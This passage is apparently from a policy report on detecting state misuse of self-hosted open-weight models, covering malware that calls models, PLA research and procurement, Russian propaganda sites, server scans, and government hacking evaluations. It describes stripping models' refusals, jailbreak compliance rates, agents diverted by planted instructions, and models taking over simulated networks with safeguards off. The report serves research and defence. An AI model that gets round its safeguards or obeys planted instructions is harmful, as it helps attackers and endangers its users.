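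The table also shows why a count should separate experiments from operations. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five kinds of malware with new AI features. It marked PROMPTFLUX and the ransomware PROMPTLOCK as experimental, and had seen the other three in operations. One of those three, QUIETVAULT, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. The AI company behind such a tool would probably see the requests as coming from the victim.

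Google ran the model in all three Gemini cases, so it could act against the malware as well as analyse it. It disabled assets connected with PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, and used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to strengthen Gemini's safeguards. Security Affairs noted that malware with a built-in key is fragile because it loses access to the model once the provider revokes the key. Hugging Face, for example, could have revoked the tokens in LAMEHUG. PROMPTSPY's developers had prepared for revocation by letting its operators supply new keys remotely. In UNC6508's case, there was no key for an AI company to revoke, so the victim had to find the model and remove it.

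### Signs of a model in the code

Most of the help hackers get from models comes before an attack, when they write their tools, so investigators have only the finished code to examine. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's attack on a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The attack code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw. It did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not say which model was used.

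Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed filler code in two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to a language model. Both were used in Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Comments in CANFAIL label certain blocks of code as unused, so the hackers probably asked a model for filler to disguise the program's purpose and forgot to delete the model's comments. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no useful reason. The filler in both could have come from almost any capable model, whether a company hosted it or the hackers ran it themselves.

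Images can be more informative than program code, which seldom carries anything like a watermark. Help Net Security reported that suspected North Korean hackers posing as recruiters used profile photos that carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The watermark showed that the photos were AI-generated and narrowed down which tools could have made them.

Even investigators who have an attacker's server may not be able to tell which model wrote an attack script. The exposed server on which Google found exploit_agent was connected to several models, some commercial and some local. A script from such a server could have come from any of them unless the server's logs recorded which one wrote it.

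Careless hackers are easier to detect from these stylistic signs, since careful ones can delete the comments. The signs are also losing their value, because so many programmers now use AI that finding traces of it in malware reveals little about the author.

### Misuse with no breached network

A victim's network holds evidence only of what happened on it, so forensic evidence covers only part of how hackers use models. GTG-20006 used Claude to sort stolen files. If a group did the same with a self-hosted model, the victim would find no trace of the sorting. The same is true of using a model to choose targets, translate documents or rehearse a phishing conversation.

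Influence and surveillance operations often involve no intrusion. When Chinese police used local models to harass critics on public platforms, investigators could study the posts but not the computers that produced them. Mali's interception system was designed to take data from phone companies, so Malians whose calls it analysed would have no logs to give investigators.

The intrusions that are discovered are not a representative sample either. Ukraine has years of practice looking for Russian hackers, and Google's findings draw partly on organisations that called in Mandiant. A small university or a poor country's foreign ministry may never investigate a breach, or may investigate it without checking whether the attackers used a model.

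Governments could improve this evidence fairly cheaply by asking incident responders to record, for every suspected state intrusion, whether they looked for a model and what they found. Suppose responders checked 200 such intrusions and found a self-hosted model in four. Officials would then know that at least 2% of those intrusions involved one. The true share could be much higher, but officials could track this minimum from year to year, which they cannot do with a handful of striking cases.

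## Evidence from public documents, propaganda and internet scans

State users sometimes reveal their own use of open-weight models. Military researchers publish papers about tools they have built, armies advertise for suppliers, and propagandists post their output publicly. Leaked company files and internet scans provide further evidence. Investigators can use all of this without an AI provider's logs or access to a victim's network, so they may learn of self-hosted models they could not otherwise detect.

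### Research papers

Research papers are easy to attribute because their authors name their institutions, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone uses what they built.

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on for Reuters that November. They had reviewed a June paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which are part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built ChatBIT from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. According to the Taipei Times (2024) version of the story, they added their own parameters to make a tool for gathering and processing intelligence.

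Meta responded that the PLA was not authorised to use Llama. That may have been true under the model's licence, but Meta could not take back weights the researchers already had.

The paper is good evidence that PLA researchers could adapt Llama and thought it worth the effort, but not that any intelligence unit relied on ChatBIT. Military academies, like other universities, build prototypes that nobody adopts, and researchers who want funding have a reason to stress the military value of their work. An army is also unlikely to publish details of a system it depends on, so the most important uses may never appear in a journal.

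Papers also arrive too late to guide most release decisions. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the ChatBIT paper came out 11 months later, and Reuters reported on it five months after that. By the time the paper appeared, Meta had released Llama 3.

A later Reuters story, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026), covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases. Many of the papers and patents describe using distillation to make small models that the researchers can run themselves.

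One of these papers came from PLA Unit 96941, a Beijing unit that works on military intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI's logs might have shown someone asking for summaries of code, which programmers do all the time. The paper reveals how the summaries were later used, which OpenAI could not have learned from its logs however closely it monitored them.

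Several of the other papers describe work that is still far from battlefield use. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, for example, ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations at sea. A government could use such a paper to judge what the PLA is working towards, but it would need other evidence to say that Chinese ships carry the system.

### Procurement notices

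A request for bids shows that a military is at least considering a purchase. The PLA publishes many such requests on a procurement website, and Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total, though most of what the PLA buys presumably has nothing to do with AI.

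*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers identified the requests using keyword searches and a language model. They had a model translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

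The figure of 9,000 is easy to misuse because it includes drones, virtual reality and data management as well as language models. The researchers chose not to count requests by technique or military task because some were too vague and others covered several at once.

Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, later wrote *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes several requests for commercial language models that name DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that drew on further notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

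| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for an office network, to adapt locally | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range, where staff practise attacks and defence | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
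| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and AI agents, developed on an isolated network | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

The notice from May 2026 required all four model families to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. Public evidence that a state intends to self-host is rarely clearer. But intending to run a model is different from misusing it. Another notice, from July 2026, called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions, so an official who counted every military request for an open-weight model as misuse would include routine hospital work.

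The two cyber ranges pose another counting problem, because both notices asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in the same words. They may describe two stages of one project, or one unit may have copied another's specification. A range is also a training environment, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

After the PLA requests a product, it still has to choose a supplier, the supplier has to deliver, and someone has to use the product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers the choice of supplier, using 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties won the most contracts. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won a majority of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. The two findings are compatible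 because DeepSeek tools are a small and recent part of the market. An award is stronger evidence than a request because it names a supplier, but the product may still fail.

Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military specialists at an artillery and air defence academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They considered its V3 model more suitable, but found that it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Most police uses were still pilots, and officers mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents. Some direct evidence of use comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research, but it is unclear whether the team ran the model itself.

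Outsiders can check only part of this work. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual requests, partly because the documents were sensitive and partly because they were no longer online. Researchers who want to track PLA purchases from year to year therefore need to save the notices as they appear. The PLA could also stop publishing the notices, or stop naming models in them, at any time.

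The language models named in these notices are Chinese, which is the most relevant detail for decisions about American open-weight models. Many notices in CSET's collection also require domestic technology. Restricting the next American open-weight model would do little to disrupt projects that already specify DeepSeek or Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick use the notices to argue for a different policy, limiting China's access to American chips, which they say would slow the companies whose models the PLA wants.

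The PLA may well have moved from Llama to Chinese models, since the Chinese models have improved greatly, but ChatBIT and the tenders together don't show that it has. ChatBIT came from a research paper, and researchers can experiment with foreign software that a purchasing office would never approve. Showing a change would require comparing older papers with newer ones, or older tenders with newer ones.

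### CopyCop's fake news sites

Propaganda, unlike papers and tenders, shows the output of a working operation. CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a Russian network that runs fake local news sites and passes false stories to friendly influencers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 new sites in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The security company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation.

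Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop very likely generates its articles with self-hosted models. It based this conclusion on several clues, none of which would be enough alone.

The first was text that the operators forgot to delete. In February 2025, an article on one fake American news site included a model's reply to its instructions. The reply contained an offer to rewrite the supplied text in JSON, a format that programs can easily read, and a note that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. This shows that a program was feeding news stories to a model and publishing the results unchecked, but not where the model was running.

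In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people often use to chat with models on their own servers. Open WebUI can also connect to commercial services, so the page is consistent with self-hosting but doesn't prove it. Dougan's later interview with French media gave stronger evidence. The footage showed one of his scripts, which contained a command to restart Ollama, a free program for running models locally. He also said in the interview that he did not rely on commercial models.

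Dougan had discussed his plans at a round table in Moscow in January 2025. He complained that Western models were biased against Russia, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama (one altered to refuse fewer requests), and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

Recorded Future used these remarks and the January 2023 date to narrow down the model. It suggested Dolphin and Lexi, two uncensored versions of Llama, because they were the most popular of about the right age. This is the weakest part of the analysis. Models often misstate when their knowledge ends, and Recorded Future gives that date as March 2023 for the underlying Llama model. The report also calls that model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. Dougan could easily have chosen a less popular version. Both candidates were ready-made models that anyone could download. Dougan wanted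 to train a model on Russian news, but the evidence does not show that he did.

The evidence for a link to the Russian state comes from *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury, which had reported that the GRU paid for Dougan's AI servers. Recorded Future presents its own findings as supporting the *Post*'s account. In its first report on the network, Recorded Future (2024) noted that Dougan has denied that his sites belong to a Russian influence operation.

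It is unclear whether CopyCop was displaced from a commercial service. Dougan's complaints about the political slant of Western models suggest that he had tried them and found them unhelpful, but nothing he is known to have said suggests that he feared detection or had lost an account. Recorded Future lists self-hosted models among the network's newly observed methods, but CopyCop may have adopted them earlier. To establish displacement, investigators would need evidence that CopyCop had used a particular commercial service and then stopped. If it did leave one, the refusals built into commercial models may have mattered more than the monitoring.

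Self-hosting had a drawback. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and other articles contained replies in which the model had misunderstood what the operators wanted. Those mistakes helped investigators. A network that used a better model, or searched its articles for phrases from such replies before publishing them, would be harder to catch.

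The model also contributed fairly little. Recorded Future examined 35 of the new American-themed sites and found that 29 had so far only republished news from elsewhere, which a model had almost certainly rewritten. This filler made the sites look like real news outlets. The fake interviews and false accusations that sometimes reached large audiences probably came from Dougan and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. AI made it cheaper to open sites in new languages, including Swahili and Turkish. But both of Recorded Future's candidate models have only about 8 billion parameters and would run on a good home computer, so the case provides little evidence about the danger of releasing much larger models.

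### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked files can reveal an operation before anyone has recognised its output. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson discovered 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The New York Times* reported on the documents in August 2025. Goldstein published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so readers can examine the evidence themselves, which they cannot do with an AI company's logs.

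The documents describe a product called GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. According to Lawfare, the system collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and generates lasting fake personas. The documents also describe operations aimed at Hong Kong's protests in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or working on any election. After the *Times* contacted GoLaxy, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website, according to a copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database. The article says the leak apparently came from an employee unhappy about pay and conditions. Such a person might want to embarrass the company, but would also have had access to genuine files. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" at first and needed more time with the material.

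Even if every page is genuine, some of the claims may be exaggerated, since a company looking for government contracts has good reason to overstate its clients and results. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, are careful to write that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

There is even less evidence about open-weight models. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* cites Goldstein as saying that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, but DeepSeek did not release its first models until late 2023. Some of the undated pages may well be newer. Even if GoLaxy did use DeepSeek, it could have done so through the developer's own service, and DeepSeek would then have had records of that use. The documents are much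 better evidence of what GoLaxy offered its clients than of which model it used or where the model ran.

Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation, has since analysed the plans for Taiwan in the GoLaxy documents, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report on Chinese firms that sell influence campaigns, also discusses the company. Both studies help explain the files, but they are based on the same leak, so neither independently confirms its contents.

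### Scans of exposed servers

A scan can find self-hosted models whose owners have never mentioned them. Ollama, the program in Dougan's script, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet. Anyone who knows the address can then list its models and often use them.

SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, looked for such machines with Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. China had the largest share, a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

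The total makes the network sound more permanent than it is. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared in the scans only once, and about 23,000 (13%) accounted for roughly three-quarters of all observations. Home internet connections also sometimes change address, so if the researchers identified hosts by address, they may have counted some machines more than once. An earlier Censys study, *Ollama Drama*, identified only 10,600 exposed Ollama installations with high confidence. The number of exposed machines may have grown a lot between the two studies, but a total built up over 293 days will exceed a shorter count even if the number exposed at any one time stays the same.

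A server is usually exposed because its owner wanted to reach a model from another device, or changed a setting without understanding it, so exposure alone does not show misuse. The scan can show which models are on a machine and some of its settings, but not what people ask the models. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could see only instructions that the servers displayed. Some of the owners may be criminals, while others probably want to write violent fiction or dislike being refused.

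A scan also provides little information about who owns the hosts. Beijing accounted for 30% of the Chinese hosts, but the city has many universities and technology companies as well as ministries. The researchers could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19% of all hosts, depending on the method. A competent intelligence service would keep its models off the public internet, so a scan is most likely to miss the machines that matter most to a threat assessment.

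State hackers could, however, use other people's exposed servers. They would need no account and pay nothing, and anyone tracing the traffic would find a stranger's computer. SentinelLABS warns about this kind of theft but does not report a case involving a state. Nearly half the hosts also advertised the ability to call other software, which makes them more useful to an intruder. Researchers could learn more by setting up decoy servers and recording what strangers ask them to do. This would produce evidence of misuse, but only by people looking for free models, and a government with its own hardware has little need to look for them.

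Scans are more useful when investigators already know whose machine they are looking at. Dougan's login page was informative because Recorded Future had other reasons to connect the address with him, and investigators would have learned very little from the same page on an unknown server.

A scan can also show which models people run. In the SentinelLABS study, the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for fairly ordinary hardware. These data help estimate how quickly the public takes up a new release, but they are a poor guide to what a state would run, since a state can afford far bigger machines.

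### Download counts

Download figures are the easiest evidence to find but the least informative about misuse. Platforms such as Hugging Face publish them for each model, along with the number of derivatives, which are modified versions posted by others. Luong (2026) used a derivative count in *Two Loops* to show how widely developers had adopted Chinese models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, more than any other family.

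Qwen's download figures are reasonable evidence of its popularity among developers, but a government cannot use them to work out how many people use it. A company whose servers fetch a fresh copy of the model at every restart might account for 10,000 downloads a year, while a military unit that downloads it once and copies it to 500 computers on an isolated network would account for one. If the unit got its copy from another website or a contractor's hard drive, it would not appear in the figures.

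People can also misuse a model without downloading it. The LAMEHUG malware sent its requests to a copy of Qwen that was already running on a hosting service, so its victims' computers never needed the weights. Derivatives make monitoring harder still, because many are compressed copies of the same model, and once somebody has renamed one, users may not know what they are running.

The purpose of a download is even harder to infer. The researchers who made ChatBIT and a student writing a thesis could have downloaded the same file. A sudden rise in downloads from one country might follow a government order, a popular tutorial or a new phone app.

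The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of the use was hard to track. To find out what particular companies were doing, the House committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Qwen for customer support.

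Governments cannot question a foreign intelligence service in this way. They could ask a download platform which accounts and network addresses were used for particular downloads, if the platform keeps those records. That might occasionally expose a careless user, but anyone who wanted to avoid being identified could download the weights through a rented server in another country.

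## Capability tests as a substitute for watching use

A government cannot see what a foreign intelligence service does with a downloaded model, but it can download the same model and test its capabilities. These tests can also serve as the leading indicators that NTIA wanted. However, they show only what a state could do with the model.

### How a test runs

In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which describes in detail how it set up its test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier.

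To test hacking ability, CAISI used two sets of tasks. ExploitBench covers 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of that software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attacks range in strength from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. CTF-Archive, the other set, has 285 difficult puzzles from a security platform developed at Arizona State University.

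CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, much as a state user might. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that a faulty installation was not lowering the model's performance. It accessed the American comparison models through APIs.

Closed models usually have two kinds of safeguard: refusals learned in training and separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. When CAISI measured hacking ability, it used versions of the American models without the filters but left every model's trained refusals in place. This is a sensible way to compare raw ability, but ordinary customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also face the filters, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals. For a hacker, the open model is therefore closer to the American ones than the scores suggest.

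CAISI tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build attacks without being told of any malicious purpose.

To combine results from different tasks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

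A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then converts them to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. A single score can hide that a model is good at mathematics but poor at hacking, so CAISI's GLM-5.2 report also has a separate scale for hacking.

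### What CAISI found

The AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and the first results came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model scored higher than DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

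DeepSeek's most secure model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Neither figure helps much in judging state misuse, because an agency that runs the model itself can train away the refusals, and planted instructions endanger a model's users more than the users' targets.

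CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro had overtaken it by the following spring. In May 2026, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but solved about 32% of the hacking puzzles in CAISI's evaluation, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% figure from a subset of the puzzles.

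GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed models. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the strongest closed models, reaching 21% of the possible milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested the next model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had opened the model to hosted use on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, while Moonshot could still have changed its mind about publishing the weights, which is rare for tests of open models.

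Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran code of its choice, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

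Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. Scores also depend on the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

### Objections to the comparisons

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro drew the most criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. It also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had given some grounds for this suspicion by greeting the first evaluation with the words "American AI dominates".

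Another complaint, from Takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), an article in Russian, was that nobody outside could reproduce the results, because two of the nine benchmarks were closed and DeepSeek did worst on those. This is right, except that DeepSeek did worse on a public benchmark. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 and 34 percentage points on the closed benchmarks, which test abstract reasoning and software engineering, and by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, which the article treats as private but CAISI lists as public.

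CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which would have prevented it from picking them after seeing the scores. It could still have started with a set that suited American models. However, *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason for the smaller gap on public tests is that developers tune their models to them, or that the answers end up in the training data. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to ability, though outsiders cannot check the results.

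Critics also disliked CAISI's price comparison, which excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive than DeepSeek's and left only GPT-5.4 mini. This did not affect the eight-month estimate. It also did not make the American side look good, since DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 evaluation had found a comparable American model 35% cheaper on average.

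### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models measure the time between the release of an open-weight model and the release of the earliest closed model that did as well. The result depends a good deal on the tasks used to compare them.

AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and its simulated networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. AISI calls such measures "inexact predictors of performance", because some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, and some long ones are easy.

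The most recent estimate comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he used a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company often changes its main one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

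| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 to 6 months |

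Even for a single model, the estimates can differ by a factor of nearly two. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on Artificial Analysis's scores, matches it with GPT-5.4 and estimates a gap of 3.4 months. AISI's estimate is the most useful for a decision about hacking. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months.

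These gaps are as of the day an open model came out, and they grow until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on Raschka's index, 93 days after a closed model reached its score. Raschka also counts from a closed model's public release, so the true gap is longer when a developer holds a model back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Hardware also limits which open models an attacker can run. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's figures come from hosted models, and that the best open model able to run on one server scored ten points below the leader. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 specialised processors. A government can buy those, but a group like UNC6508 probably has to use a smaller model if it hides the model in a victim's cloud account.

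### From a lag to a runway

To estimate how long they have to make policy, officials need a capability, the date a closed model gained it, and the lag before open models match it. AISI provided a good candidate for the capability on 1 December 2026, when it reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had no planted route for an attacker to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator of the research department's Windows systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

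OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. The network also had no cloud services or real users. On the other hand, nobody helped the models, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than it saw. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the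 network probably better defended than many real ones.

UNIAN also reports that OpenAI had released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, in mid-November. If AISI's lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model could reach the same level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. But the lag should be counted from the release of GPT-6 Astra, which was already public by 24 October, when *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compared it with other models. Counting from that date gives a range of late February to late May, or earlier if GPT-6 Astra was released before then. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI says only that open-weight models may reach this level in 2027.

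The Last Ones offers a rough check on this arithmetic. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 did so about three months later, in July, but only once in ten attempts. Officials would need to decide beforehand whether the runway ends when an open model can complete the test at all or when it can do so reliably. The estimate could also be too short. AISI warned that its lag figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

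### Hacking data left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open model can try to make it worse at hacking before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing data about hacking from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

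In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Removing the data therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still find security flaws, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

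The filtered model, K3.1 Pro, is also much better at hacking than Kimi K3, which the American and British institutes had tested only three months earlier. Franzen reports that Artificial Analysis's scores rose from 58% to 95% on one hacking test and from 41% to 64% on a broader index. The filtering probably had a small effect partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model started with whatever hacking knowledge was in the old one.

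Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals, because someone has to teach it the skill again. That may well stop an amateur, but a state hacking service could retrain the model using its own attack code and experienced staff.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard allows a developer to release any model whose cyber capabilities closed models already match, even though a downloaded copy lacks the filters and monitoring that come with closed models.

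### Checking tests against observed use

Analysts can't learn from a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro whether any government intends to use it, or which model a government has adopted. In July 2025, the Russian group APT28 used malware, LAMEHUG, that called a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, although much stronger open-weight models were available. An analyst who assumed that state hackers use the best model they can download would have been wrong about that operation.

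Success against defended targets is harder still to predict. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success, at very little cost to a state. But in a real network, early failures might alert the defenders, whereas AISI's simulations have no penalty for setting off alarms. Results also vary between tests of the same model. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest, though it never failed a completed run of Zero Energy.

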